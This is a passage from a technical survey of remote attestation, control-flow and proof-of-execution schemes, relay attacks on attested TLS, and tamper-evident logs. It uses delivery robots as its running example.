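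VRASED's overhead is modest. On a version of the MSP430, a common low-power microcontroller, it added about 6% more logic, 4.5 kilobytes of read-only memory and 2.3 kilobytes of reserved working memory. Measuring 4 kilobytes took 3.6 million cycles, or 0.45 seconds at 8 MHz. SMART needed 9.2 million cycles for the same task. Sancus, which computes its tag entirely in hardware, needed only 1.3 million, but its extra hardware used twelve times as many logic tables as VRASED's. VRASED ran on a reprogrammable test chip, and a robot maker cannot add its module to microcontrollers that have already left the factory. The measurement also blocks all other tasks, and half a second is a long time for a wheel controller. To avoid this, *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) measures memory in small blocks in a secret order and allows interrupts between blocks.

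Some of the assumptions behind these proofs did not hold in practice. In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) studied VRASED and a version of Sancus that also had a security proof. They found many attacks on the implementations, each of which violated a property that the designers had proved. The causes included programming errors, differences between the model and the real hardware, and attacker abilities that the model left out. One attack used the timing of direct memory accesses to learn what protected code was doing. They supplied patches but warned that these repair individual flaws without ruling out others. The proofs are still useful, since the attempt to write one exposed the flaw in SMART. But a buyer who reads "formally verified" on a data sheet should ask whether anyone has tried to attack the finished chip.

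### Malware that leaves before the check

Even a perfect VRASED would miss malware that erases itself before the next attestation. Suppose the operator attests the robot's motor board at noon and at one o'clock. An attacker installs malware at 12:05, drives the robot somewhere it should not go, and restores the approved program at 12:50. Both reports are valid and accurate. Keeping the schedule secret does not help much, because the request passes through software that the attacker may control, and the malware can erase itself when a request arrives. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of electricity meters that an attacker reprograms to report false consumption and restores before each billing check. TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use" and is the usual abbreviation for this gap.

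Measuring more often narrows the gap. In *ERASMUS*, a device measures itself at regular intervals and stores the results until a verifier collects them. But if a measurement takes one second, a board that measures itself every ten seconds spends a tenth of its time doing so, and malware that stays for less than nine seconds can still go undetected. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon conclude that closing the gap this way could leave the device too little processor time for its real work.

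Their remedy, RATA, uses a hardware module that detects every write to the program memory and stores the time of the latest one where no software can alter it. The measuring routine includes this time in the authenticated report, and the verifier compares it with the time of the operator's last authorised update. In the example, the one o'clock report would give 12:50 as the time of the last change, although the operator's last update was a month earlier. The verifier could not tell from this what the malware did, or even that it was malware, but it could no longer assume that the board had run only the authorised program since that update.

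One version of RATA needs a trustworthy clock, which few small boards have. The other uses the verifier's requests to date changes. After a change to memory, the module stores the nonce of the next genuine request. The verifier looks up when it sent that nonce and can conclude that the last change happened before that request and that nothing has changed since. If the operator attests the board once an hour, the verifier can date a change only to within an hour, but it will still detect every change.

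RATA also makes most checks faster. If the time of the last change is the same as it was at the last full measurement, the program has not changed, and the board only has to authenticate that time. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) reports that this takes about 50 milliseconds for 8 kilobytes at 8 MHz, compared with one second for VRASED. The difference grows with the size of the program.

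RATA has machine-checked proofs like VRASED's. It inherits VRASED's assumptions and also assumes that the processor executes instructions only from program memory. On a chip that also runs code from data memory, malware could operate without writing to the region that the module monitors.

The version without a clock also has to recognise genuine requests, since an attacker who can forge them can interfere with its record of time. The board checks each request by comparing its tag with the correct one. Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck (2025) found in *Wait a Cycle* that the time this comparison takes reveals how much of a guessed tag is correct. The programmers had written the comparison routine to replace an earlier one that leaked in a similar way. For a 32-byte tag, guessing byte by byte takes at most 256 × 32 = 8,192 attempts instead of up to 2²⁵⁶. The new routine also leaks whether a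 wrong byte is too high or too low, which reduces the total to roughly 8 × 32 = 256. RATA and two other designs with security proofs use the same routine. Van Dijck and colleagues say that the consequences depend on the application. The attacker only needs to run their own code on the board, which all of these designs assume is possible.

DICE has a check-to-use gap of its own, because the key that its loader gives the motor program reflects only what the loader measured at start-up. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) demonstrates how to steal such a key on a commercial microcontroller, the nRF52840. The attacker exploits a bug in the running program and uses return-oriented programming to write the program's key and malware into permanent memory. At the next restart, the loader measures the malware correctly and derives a different key for it, but the malware answers the verifier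 with the stolen key instead. A record of the last change would reveal the writes to permanent memory, but not the first stage of the attack, in which the processor ran only approved instructions in an unapproved order.

### Evidence of the path a program took

To detect that first stage, the verifier needs evidence of the order in which instructions ran. *C-FLAT* (2016) introduced control-flow attestation to provide it. A program consists of blocks of instructions that run straight through, joined by branches, calls and returns. An analysis tool finds the possible sequences of blocks in advance. Another tool modifies the program so that it reports each transition between blocks to trusted code in an isolated part of the processor. This code chains the blocks' identifiers into a single hash, as a TPM register does with measurements. At the end, the trusted code authenticates the hash together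 with the verifier's nonce. If an attacker strings together fragments of approved code, the program follows a sequence that the analysis did not find, so the hash does not match any that the verifier accepts.

Loops make a single hash impractical. If each pass through a loop can take one of two paths, twenty passes give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, legitimate hashes. C-FLAT therefore hashes each distinct path through a loop separately and reports how many times the program took it. In this example, it reports two hashes and two counts. C-FLAT was tested on an open-source syringe pump. If a pump's motor advances one step per pass through a loop, the count also shows how much fluid the pump dispensed.

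How much attestation slows a program depends on how often the program branches. If recording a transition takes 50 cycles, a program with a recorded transition every 1,000 cycles takes 5% longer to run, while one with a transition every 25 cycles takes three times as long. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) found this pattern in real programs. A Python interpreter and a chess engine, which branch constantly, had the largest overheads, while a fluid simulation with long stretches of arithmetic had a small one. The design keeps the log in a protected part of the same process, so adding an entry takes little more time than an ordinary function call. Attestation of this kind should add little overhead to a wheel controller that mostly does arithmetic, but a lot to a navigation program written in Python.

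Other researchers have moved the recording into hardware. Dessouky, Zeitouni and colleagues (2017) designed a circuit, LO-FAT, that follows the program's branches without any change to the software, but a robot maker would need a custom chip to use it. Recent designs use features of processors already on sale. *RunPBA* (2025) uses two protections in newer Arm microcontrollers, which authenticate return addresses and mark where indirect jumps may land. *HPCCFA* (2026) uses the counters that processors keep for tuning performance. *WarpGuard* (2026) concerns programs that run partly on graphics processors.

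*HPCCFA* also distinguishes attestation from control-flow integrity, which blocks certain illegitimate jumps when they happen. Attestation only lets someone discover them later. If a hijacked motor program drives the robot into a wall, attestation won't prevent the collision, but it will give the operator good evidence of the hijack afterward.

### A legitimate path to an unsafe speed

Even complete evidence of the path can be consistent with dangerous behaviour. Consider a simple motor routine:

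1. Read the speed that the navigation computer requests.
2. If the request is above the speed limit, go to step 3. Otherwise, go to step 4.
3. Replace the request with the limit.
4. Multiply the speed by a scale factor and send the result to the motor.

The speed limit is 1.5 metres per second, and the motor needs a command of 50 for each metre per second. Both numbers are stored in ordinary data memory. A bug in the code that reads incoming messages lets an attacker overwrite either of them without changing the program. The faulty navigation computer requests 4 metres per second.

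| | Intact values | Altered limit | Altered scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit in memory (m/s) | 1.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Scale factor in memory | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Path through the routine | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Command sent to the motor | 75 | 200 | 300 |
| Actual speed (m/s) | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

With the altered limit, the routine skips step 3, as it does whenever somebody requests a speed below the limit, so the verifier accepts the path. Dessouky and colleagues say such attacks cause a permissible but unintended path. The verifier could detect the problem only if it also received the requested speed, 4 metres per second. With the altered scale factor, the robot travels at four times its limit, but the path is the same as in an intact run, so even a complete record of the path cannot distinguish the two runs.

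The evidence therefore has to cover data as well. One method is to keep a protected copy of each critical variable. Added code updates the copy when the routine legitimately sets the scale factor, and compares the scale factor with its copy when the routine reads it. The overwritten value of 200 would not match the protected value of 50. Another method is to check which instruction last wrote a value and reject the value if the program's design does not allow that instruction to write it.

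*ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines checks on the values of critical variables with checks on the addresses that the program reads. It also splits control-flow checking between the vehicle and a remote verifier. The vehicle checks short segments of the execution path and records which ones it has already validated, while the verifier examines the whole path afterwards. This gives the vehicle a chance to react before the verifier answers. In tests on autopilots for robotic vehicles, the overhead stayed within real-time limits, and operations finished faster than with earlier methods of attesting or enforcing correct execution.

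This protection depends on the developer marking the right variables as critical. If the developer marks the speed limit but forgets the scale factor, the attack in the last column succeeds. The method also cannot detect a wrong value that arrives by an approved route. If the operator's configuration tool wrongly sets the scale factor to 200, the variable and its protected copy still match.

### Proofs of execution and of whole missions

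A verifier may need to know whether a particular routine ran and what it produced, more than which path execution took. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) presents APEX, which extends VRASED to prove this. Its hardware keeps a one-bit flag that is 1 only if the processor ran the chosen routine from its first instruction to its last without interruption, and nothing has since changed the routine or its output. The authenticated report covers the routine's code, its output and the flag.

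For the motor routine, such a proof would include the command that the routine sent. The flag would be 1 in all three columns of the table, because the approved code ran correctly on whatever values it found. But a verifier that has the approved limit and scale factor can calculate that no command should exceed 75 and reject 200 and 300. Without those two values, it could confirm only that the approved routine had produced the commands. A proof of execution can also show that a distance reading came from the approved sensor routine rather than from malware, although the sensor may still be wrong.

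APEX's ban on interruptions is a problem for robots, where a timer may interrupt the processor a thousand times a second to keep the motors steady. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents PEARTS, which produces proofs of execution alongside the tasks of a real-time operating system. It runs on commodity microcontrollers, so a robot maker doesn't need a modified processor. The operating system can suspend the routine whose execution is being proved, run an urgent task, and resume the routine later. Trusted code prevents other tasks from tampering with the routine while it is suspended.

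A delivery consists of thousands of such routines, and they have to run on time, because a correct braking command is of little use half a second late. In *ARI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) define a property called real-time mission execution integrity, which requires a vehicle to execute its mission correctly and on time. Recording everything would slow the vehicle too much, so their system divides the vehicle's software into compartments, and a policy sets how much detail to record about each. An operator might record every branch in the braking code but only the entries and exits of the code that flashes the lights. The researchers tested a prototype on five platforms and asked 21 developers to try it.

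As with IMA, a valid report covers only what the policy records, so an attack confined to a lightly recorded compartment may leave no trace. Someone who understands the vehicle well has to write the policy.

VRASED resets the microcontroller at any violation, which is reasonable for an electricity meter but could leave a moving robot without control of its wheels. An attacker who cannot forge a report might instead trigger resets while the robot is on a busy road. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) proposes a hardware design, PAIR, that stops the task responsible for a violation and lets the others continue. If malware takes over the code that reads radio messages, the braking task can still stop the robot. If malware takes over the braking task, stopping that task is safe only when the robot has another way to brake.

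## Formal analysis of which machine is answering

A verifier can carry out every check described so far and still be wrong about which machine it is dealing with. Suppose a stranger's robot waits at the apartment door while one of the operator's healthy robots stands in the depot. The door controller sends a nonce, the stranger's robot forwards it to the depot, and the healthy robot signs a quote. The stranger's robot then presents this quote as its own. The signature, nonce and measurements are all correct because an approved robot has just signed the quote. The quote shows that an approved robot exists, but not that it is the one at the other end of the connection.

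This is a relay attack. The attacker forges nothing, so stronger signatures do not help. In a diversion attack, the connection does end at the machine the evidence describes, but it is the wrong machine, such as a rival company's robot running the same software. A designer has to tie the evidence to the connection to prevent relaying, and the client must also check which particular machine it has reached to prevent diversion.

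### Adding evidence to a TLS connection

Researchers have studied both attacks mainly for rented cloud computers, where a client wants to send private data to a program in a TEE. The client connects using TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. If a delivery company used the same method, the door controller would be the client and the robot the server. A TLS connection starts with a handshake:

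1. The client sends a nonce and a public value *gˣ*, and keeps *x* secret.
2. The server answers with *gʸ* and keeps *y* secret. Both can now compute *gˣʸ*, which an eavesdropper cannot, and they use it to derive keys for the rest of the handshake.
3. The server sends a certificate with its name and public key, and signs the handshake so far with the matching private key.
4. Both sides confirm that they saw the same messages and derive new keys for the application's data.

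Attested TLS adds evidence to this exchange. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) promoted the combination as a way for developers to use attestation without mastering the details of how to implement it. Designs differ in when the server's hardware signs the evidence.

- Before the handshake, the server can put evidence into its certificate and reuse it for many connections, as in Intel's RA-TLS. TLS itself stays the same, but Sardar (2025) notes that the evidence is not fresh for each connection.
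- During the handshake, the server can answer the client's nonce with evidence. This needs no extra round trip, but it does need changes to TLS.
- After the handshake, the server can sign evidence that includes a value derived from the finished connection's keys. TLS stays the same, but the client has to wait for another exchange.

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, has led much of the formal work on these designs. In 2024 Sardar recommended attestation during the handshake as secure and fast, but later analyses overturned that view.

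### Diversion to another approved machine

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines RA-TLS and TLS-a, a draft IETF protocol that attests during the handshake. Both send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker can redirect the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. Someone who has compromised a single TEE could therefore use it against every client of the protocol.

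*Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding attestation in the eighth version of the IETF draft broke the server authentication that ordinary TLS provides. The team found this using ProVerif, a program that analyses models of protocols. ProVerif treats encryption, signatures and hashes as unbreakable, gives the attacker full control of the network, and looks for any sequence of messages that violates a stated goal. It may prove that no such sequence exists, produce one, or fail to decide. An attack found this way does not require breaking the cryptography, so it usually works against real systems too, provided that the model describes them correctly.

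How much diversion matters depends on why the client wants attestation. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that any machine with approved software is as trustworthy as any other, unless an attacker can physically reach it. That may be reasonable for a client who only wants a computation done in private, but not for a door that should admit only certain robots. The obvious fix is to require an ordinary certificate as well as the evidence.

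### Seven ways to tie evidence to a connection

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, started from a version of the protocol in which diversion was already fixed and looked for relay attacks. The earlier analysis had missed them because ProVerif checks only the goals that somebody writes down. The new goals all have the same form:

for all *ev*, *a*, *b*: if a client accepts evidence *ev* on a connection with secret *a*, and a server produced *ev* on a connection with secret *b*, then *a* = *b*.

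In a relay attack, the client shares *a* with the attacker, while the genuine server has a different secret *b*. Goal G1 applies the formula to the shared secret *gˣʸ*, G2 to the client's handshake key, and G3 to the key that encrypts the client's data. G3 implies G2, which implies G1.

The attacker controls the network, can request evidence from a genuine server and may obtain the private key the server uses to sign the handshake, but cannot obtain the TEE's own signing key. The server's software can write any value into a field of the evidence before the hardware signs it, and each binding method puts a different value there.

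| Value in the evidence | Where Sardar and colleagues found it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, first design |
| Separate attestation nonce | – |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | – |
| Server's public key | – |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design |
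| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Sixth version of the IETF draft |

*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, the summary Sardar (2026) sent to the IETF, reports that all seven fail even G1. They do not all fail under the same conditions. When the evidence contains only a nonce, the attacker needs no stolen key, because anyone can pass a nonce to a genuine server and bring back the answer, as the stranger's robot at the door did.

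Adding the server's public key prevents that simple relay. The client now requires the other side to sign the handshake with the matching private key, which the attacker lacks. But if the private key leaks, the attacker can sign a new handshake and present genuine evidence for the same public key. The early exporter does not prevent this because it is fixed before the server contributes anything to the connection.

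Keys can leak through physical attacks or processor flaws. They can also be badly generated, which the evidence would not reveal. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, give the example of AMD processors that could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. An attacker might be able to guess a key generated from such numbers, but the server would still get valid evidence for it.

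The team's proposed repair, which adds a cryptographic link between the evidence and the handshake and changes the message in which the server signs, achieves G2. Sardar believes that attestation during the handshake cannot achieve G3 without damaging other properties of TLS. The difficulty is that the data key depends on all the server's handshake messages, including the one that carries the evidence, so the evidence cannot contain a value derived from that key.

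It is less clear that a client needs G3. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TLSLatch, which puts a hash of the server's current *gʸ* into the evidence. Approved software inside the protected machine first confirms that one of its own connections produced this value. The client sends its data only after checking that the hash matches the *gʸ* it received. An attacker with a stolen signing key could send a *gʸ* of their own, but no genuine machine would produce evidence for it. If they forwarded the genuine *gʸ* instead, they could not decrypt anything.

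Gu and colleagues prove by hand that such an attacker can recover a random secret of *ℓ* bits with probability at most 2^−*ℓ* plus a negligible amount. The proof assumes that the protected machine keeps *y* and the keys derived from it secret. It does not cover resumed connections or an attacker who controls an approved machine that leaks data. The September draft by Sardar and colleagues requires a binding to contain a shared secret, but *gʸ* is public. TLSLatch instead relies on approved software to establish who holds *y*, which seems a fair substitute if that software is sound.

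### CVE-2026-33697 and the response

The researchers first told a vendor about the relay weakness in October 2025. Its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, CVE-2026-33697, appeared in March 2026 and covers only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the evidence was bound to a temporary TLS key but not to the connection, so an attacker who extracted the key could impersonate the service. A complete redesign in version 0.7.0 did not fix the weakness, and no patch existed when the entry appeared.

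The official record, MITRE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10 but classes the attack as local and highly complex. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation by late March. Sardar and colleagues compare this score with the scores of 2.5 to 5.9 given to several hardware attacks on TEEs, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weak because an attacker may first need a hardware attack to extract the key.

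Edgeless Systems acknowledged in July that Contrast was open to relay attacks, and OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) identifies the affected versions. Privasys, which makes attested TLS libraries, published seven advisories in September, withdrew its code for attestation during the handshake, and moved to attestation afterward. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its prototype. Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, had passed a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, but the reviewers used no formal methods and did not find the relay attack. In September the researchers still considered both Contrast and Meta's updated design vulnerable.

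Their September draft counts fourteen published entries, which overstates the number of separate flaws. Three entries record the same Cocos AI weakness in different databases, and one from Edgeless Systems concerns substituted software images. However, several IETF participants have reproduced the relay results, some with their own formal models.

The IETF set up the SEAT working group to standardise attested TLS. According to *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026), it is the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. The original draft's authors withdrew it in July 2026. A successor draft changes the binding and adds attestation after the handshake for repeated checks, but Sardar and colleagues say that its during-handshake part still permits relaying. They recommend attesting only after the handshake, arguing that a connection that stays open for hours needs repeated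 attestation anyway, so attesting during the handshake as well only adds complexity. This is a good argument for a robot's operator, who may keep one connection open all day. However, Sardar also co-authored the competing after-handshake draft, and in April could report only "no known attacks" on that approach, which is weaker than a proof.

### Did the attacks break attestation?

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) presented the findings as a possible fundamental flaw in the technology. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects that the researchers broke only one way of combining attestation with a connection. The hardware still isolates programs and its evidence is genuine.

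He is right about this, and the analysis assumes sound hardware. But a client usually uses evidence to decide whether it can safely send data to the machine it has reached, and genuine evidence is not enough to establish that without a sound binding. The distinction determines what the vendor of an affected product has to repair, but it does not change whether the user's data was at risk.

Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells an alternative that attests each protected machine first, gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and builds the private connection from that secret. He says that an impostor running identical software would never receive the secret, because it could not attest. That is true if the impostor is an ordinary computer, but a machine running identical software in a genuine TEE can attest, which is what makes diversion possible. Whoever hands out the secret must therefore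 also check which machine is requesting it, and must encrypt the secret so that only the attested machine can read it, which again means binding the evidence to a key. Attesting first does not accomplish either step, though the scheme could be secure if Anjuna does both.

### From the connection to the robot at the door

The delivery robot's evidence must first be tied to the current connection. The robot can include in the evidence a value derived from the connection's keys, and the door controller can keep the door locked until it has checked that value.

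The evidence must also come from a particular robot. In *TEE Anchor*, an organisation reads the unique identifier of each processor it owns from the manufacturer's signed data and issues a certificate for it. A verifier then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches a certificate that the organisation has not revoked. In Sakurai's tests on server processors, this added about five milliseconds to verification. A robot operator could do the same with the certified keys in its robots' TPMs. But Sakurai's scheme protects against physical attacks only because the organisation keeps its machines where attackers cannot reach them, which is impossible for delivery robots.

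With these two links in place, the door controller can conclude that it has a private connection to robot 17 and that robot 17 started approved software, but not that robot 17 is outside the door. The stranger's robot could pass every encrypted message between the door and the real robot 17 in the depot. This forwarding is harmless for a cloud client because the attacker cannot read the data. The door controller, however, responds by opening the door, which lets the stranger's robot in.

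Timing the answer could reveal the detour, but a TPM quote is far too slow. Sakurai cites a measurement of about 550 milliseconds for a single quote from a hardware TPM. Radio signals travel about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply time is uncertain by one millisecond, the robot could be 150 kilometres away. To establish that the robot is within three metres, the door would have to measure the round trip to within 20 nanoseconds. Distance-bounding methods therefore use a separate radio circuit that answers short challenges almost instantly. The circuit's key must be tied to the same robot's attestation key, or the door could measure the distance to one device and check the software of another.

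Even then, the door has located only a circuit, and a thief who removed it and the TPM and carried them to the door in a bag could pass both tests. The operator can make removal difficult, for example with a case that erases the keys when opened, and a camera can check that a robot of the right model is outside. Linking identifiers to physical places is laborious even for servers that never move. Sakurai describes a registry, run by the Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose members use measures such as witnessing a machine in person or attaching tamper-evident radio tags. A delivery robot moves all day, and someone may alter its body after the last inspection without changing any measurement.

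## Tamper-evident logs

Between inspections, the operator relies mainly on a delivery robot's own log to learn what the robot has done. The log might list the robot's positions, the commands it received and the times its lid opened. Anyone who takes over the robot has a reason to edit that log. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that 72% of incident response specialists have encountered tampered logs. A tamper-evident log lets somebody detect such edits later, but does not prevent them.

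### Chains and disposable keys

In the simplest design, a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*. If someone changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 51.

In *Traceable World State*, Li (2026) built such a chain for a robot's record of the objects around it. In 103 simulated runs of a Unitree G1 humanoid, the checks detected all 412 corruptions Li introduced, and the log took up only 1.72% more space than plain text. However, the prototype rechecks the whole log before each new entry and needed 52 seconds to write 500 entries, so a robot that writes ten entries a second would fall behind within a minute.

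Corrupted records are also easier to detect than deliberate forgery. An intruder who changes entry 50 can recompute every later hash, and Li acknowledges that nobody would notice a complete replacement unless a trusted copy of the final hash existed elsewhere. Even an intruder who doesn't recompute the hashes can change the last entry undetected. In their work on *Agent Flight Recorder*, a system for logging the actions of AI agents, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain exposed the changes at every position except the last, where no later entry held the changed entry's hash.

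Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, made forgery harder with keys that a machine uses once and then destroys. The journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, appeared in 1999. The robot begins with a secret key *A*₁, which it shares with a trusted server. For each entry *j*, it then does the following:

1. It adds the entry to the chain and obtains *h*ⱼ.
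2. It computes a message authentication code, MAC(*A*ⱼ, *h*ⱼ), and stores this tag with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ), and erases *A*ⱼ.

Suppose an intruder takes over just after entry 4,620. The robot's memory now holds *A*₄₆₂₁. The intruder can use it to compute every later key, but can't compute an earlier one without reversing the hash. To alter entry 4,000 undetected, they would need a tag made with *A*₄₀₀₀, which is no longer on the robot. The server still has *A*₁, so it can compute all the keys and check every tag.

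From entry 4,621 onward, the intruder can write anything and tag it correctly. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can prevent this, because the intruder controls what the machine logs. Correct tags show the server that nobody has altered the entries from before the intrusion, but the server needs other evidence to identify those entries. The tags also don't show that an uncompromised robot's entries were true when it wrote them.

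The method requires the robot to erase old keys completely and to tag entries promptly. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that many logging programs queue entries before tagging them. An intruder who gains control quickly can alter the queued entries, which may be the ones that describe the break-in. Their system, Nitro, tags each entry inside the Linux kernel as soon as it is created.

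Another weakness is that, as with SMART, whoever can check the tags can also forge them. This matters when the operator is a party to a dispute, because after an accident an operator who holds *A*₁ could rewrite the robot's entire log for that day. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) object that schemes of this type don't allow public auditing, while those based on public-key signatures require a lot of computation.

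### Deleting the end of the log

An intruder can also cut the log off after any entry, and the remaining entries will still have a correct chain and correct tags. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine writes a closing entry when it shuts down normally. The intruder can't forge one at an earlier position because the key for that position no longer exists. But a robot that suddenly loses power doesn't write a closing entry either, so the verifier can't tell a deletion from a power failure.

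Regular deposits with an outside party limit how much of a log can disappear. Suppose a robot starts its log at noon, writes ten entries a second, and every 60 seconds sends the outside party the number of entries and the latest hash. The 12:07:00 deposit covers 4,200 entries. If an intruder takes over at 12:07:42, after entry 4,620, they can delete the 420 entries written since that deposit without contradicting it, but not the earlier ones.

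| What the intruder does | What the verifier sees with a hash chain and deposits | What the verifier sees with disposable keys as well |
|---|---|---|
| Alters an entry from 12:06:30 | The log does not match the 12:07:00 deposit | The log does not match the deposit, and the tags are wrong |
| Replaces the last 42 seconds with invented entries | Nothing wrong | Wrong tags from entry 4,201 onward |
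| Deletes the last 42 seconds and stops reporting | A log that ends at 12:07:00, and no deposit at 12:08:00 | The same |
| Keeps the old entries and writes false ones from 12:07:42 | Nothing wrong | Nothing wrong |

The intruder can erase 420 entries in this case. If they had taken over just before a deposit, they could have erased almost 600, or 60 seconds of history, plus whatever the robot recorded while the deposit was in transit. This limit applies only to what the robot recorded before the takeover. The false entries in the last row can continue for hours, with a deposit made on time every minute.

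Schneier and Kelsey note that the designer can adjust the interval, even while the system is running. An operator might choose ten seconds for a robot on the street and ten minutes for one in a locked depot.

A deposited hash doesn't preserve the entries. If the intruder wipes the robot's storage, the deposit proves that 4,200 entries existed, but nobody can read them. A robot with a good connection should therefore upload the entries too. At 512 bytes each, the size in *Agent Flight Recorder*, ten entries a second come to about 18 megabytes an hour, which a mobile connection can usually carry. Video is much larger, so the robot might upload only hashes of the video and keep the images on board.

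The outside party must not be controlled by anyone who might want to change the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, which lets strangers check a log without first agreeing on whom to trust. At the fees they assume, a deposit every minute would cost about $9,900 a day on Ethereum and about $3.30 a day on a network built on top of it. They concede that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties can agree on one in advance, as a robot operator and a building owner presumably could. Either kind of deposit also exposes an operator who keeps two versions of a log, because only one version can match the deposit.

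Nitro, a system by Zhao and colleagues, can detect some deletions without an outside party. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored the tags in readable form beside the entries, so an intruder could delete recent entries and present an old tag as the current one. Nitro combines the tags of all entries into a running total and encrypts any copy of the total that it saves. To hide a deletion, an intruder would have to remove the deleted entries' tags from the total, but the keys needed to compute those tags are gone. The current total is held in working memory, however, so a power failure would probably erase it and leave the verifier unsure whether entries had been deleted.

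### Trees and short proofs

Checking a single entry in a hash chain can require a lot of data. Suppose a customer claims that the robot's lid opened in the wrong street. To prove that the log entry for that opening belongs to the chain, the operator has to supply data for every later entry up to the latest deposit. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that such a proof might take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million entries, compared with 3 kilobytes for their tree-structured log.

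The robot builds a Merkle tree by hashing each log entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains. It deposits the root. In a log of eight entries, the proof for entry 3 consists of three hashes: that of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The verifier hashes entry 3, hashes the result with each of these in turn, and compares the final hash with the deposited root.

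Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. For a million entries, that is at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The customer can check the entry about the lid without seeing where else the robot went.

The verifier must also check that the robot has not changed earlier entries between deposits. Crosby and Wallach added a second kind of proof for this, which compares two roots. Suppose one root covers three entries and a later one covers seven. The robot supplies just enough hashes to compute both roots. The verifier computes the old root by treating entries 4 to 7 as absent, and the new root by including them. If both results match the deposited roots, the first three entries are the same in both versions.

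These proofs detect tampering only if somebody requests them. Crosby and Wallach observe that tampering with an entry is safe when it is certain that nobody will audit it, so they consider frequent auditing part of the definition of a tamper-evident log. They also want auditors to exchange the roots they receive, in case the machine shows different histories to different people.

One prototype log processed 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures. In *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026) report over 130,000 entries a second and less than 5 megabytes of memory for a hash tree without signatures. They designed it for small connected devices but tested it on a workstation, so its speed on a robot's microcontroller is unknown.

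### Help from hardware

Custos, built by Paccagnella and colleagues, protects the signing key in a TEE instead of replacing it after every entry. Each new entry updates a running hash inside the TEE, which signs the hash only when another machine requests an audit. An update takes 0.92 microseconds, so Custos can process up to about 1.09 million entries a second. A logger that sent every entry to a TPM managed 50 on the same task. Custos slowed ordinary programs by 2% to 7%.

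The machines in a Custos network audit one another at random and keep copies of each other's logs. In a test with 100 virtual machines, each machine audited four others every ten seconds. The test used simulated TEEs because the rented computers had no real ones. The researchers replayed a recorded attack in which the intruder gained full control of one machine and immediately erased its log. Other machines had copies of all but the last two seconds of the log, and the next audit exposed the deletion three seconds later. Killing the logging program wouldn't have helped the intruder, since the TEE keeps a counter that reveals an improper shutdown at the next start.

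Robots in a fleet could audit one another in the same way if their connections were reliable enough. The protection depends on the TEE's key staying secret. Even then, the TEE will sign false entries that a compromised operating system sends it.

Software can detect that someone has wiped a disk, but it can't prevent the wiping. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) uses a separate device to record the log. Ordinary audit systems may leave entries unprotected for tens of seconds, because storing each one remotely right away would slow the machine too much. The separate device is meant to shorten this delay. A robot maker could add a similar board, like the separate recorders that the law requires in airliners.

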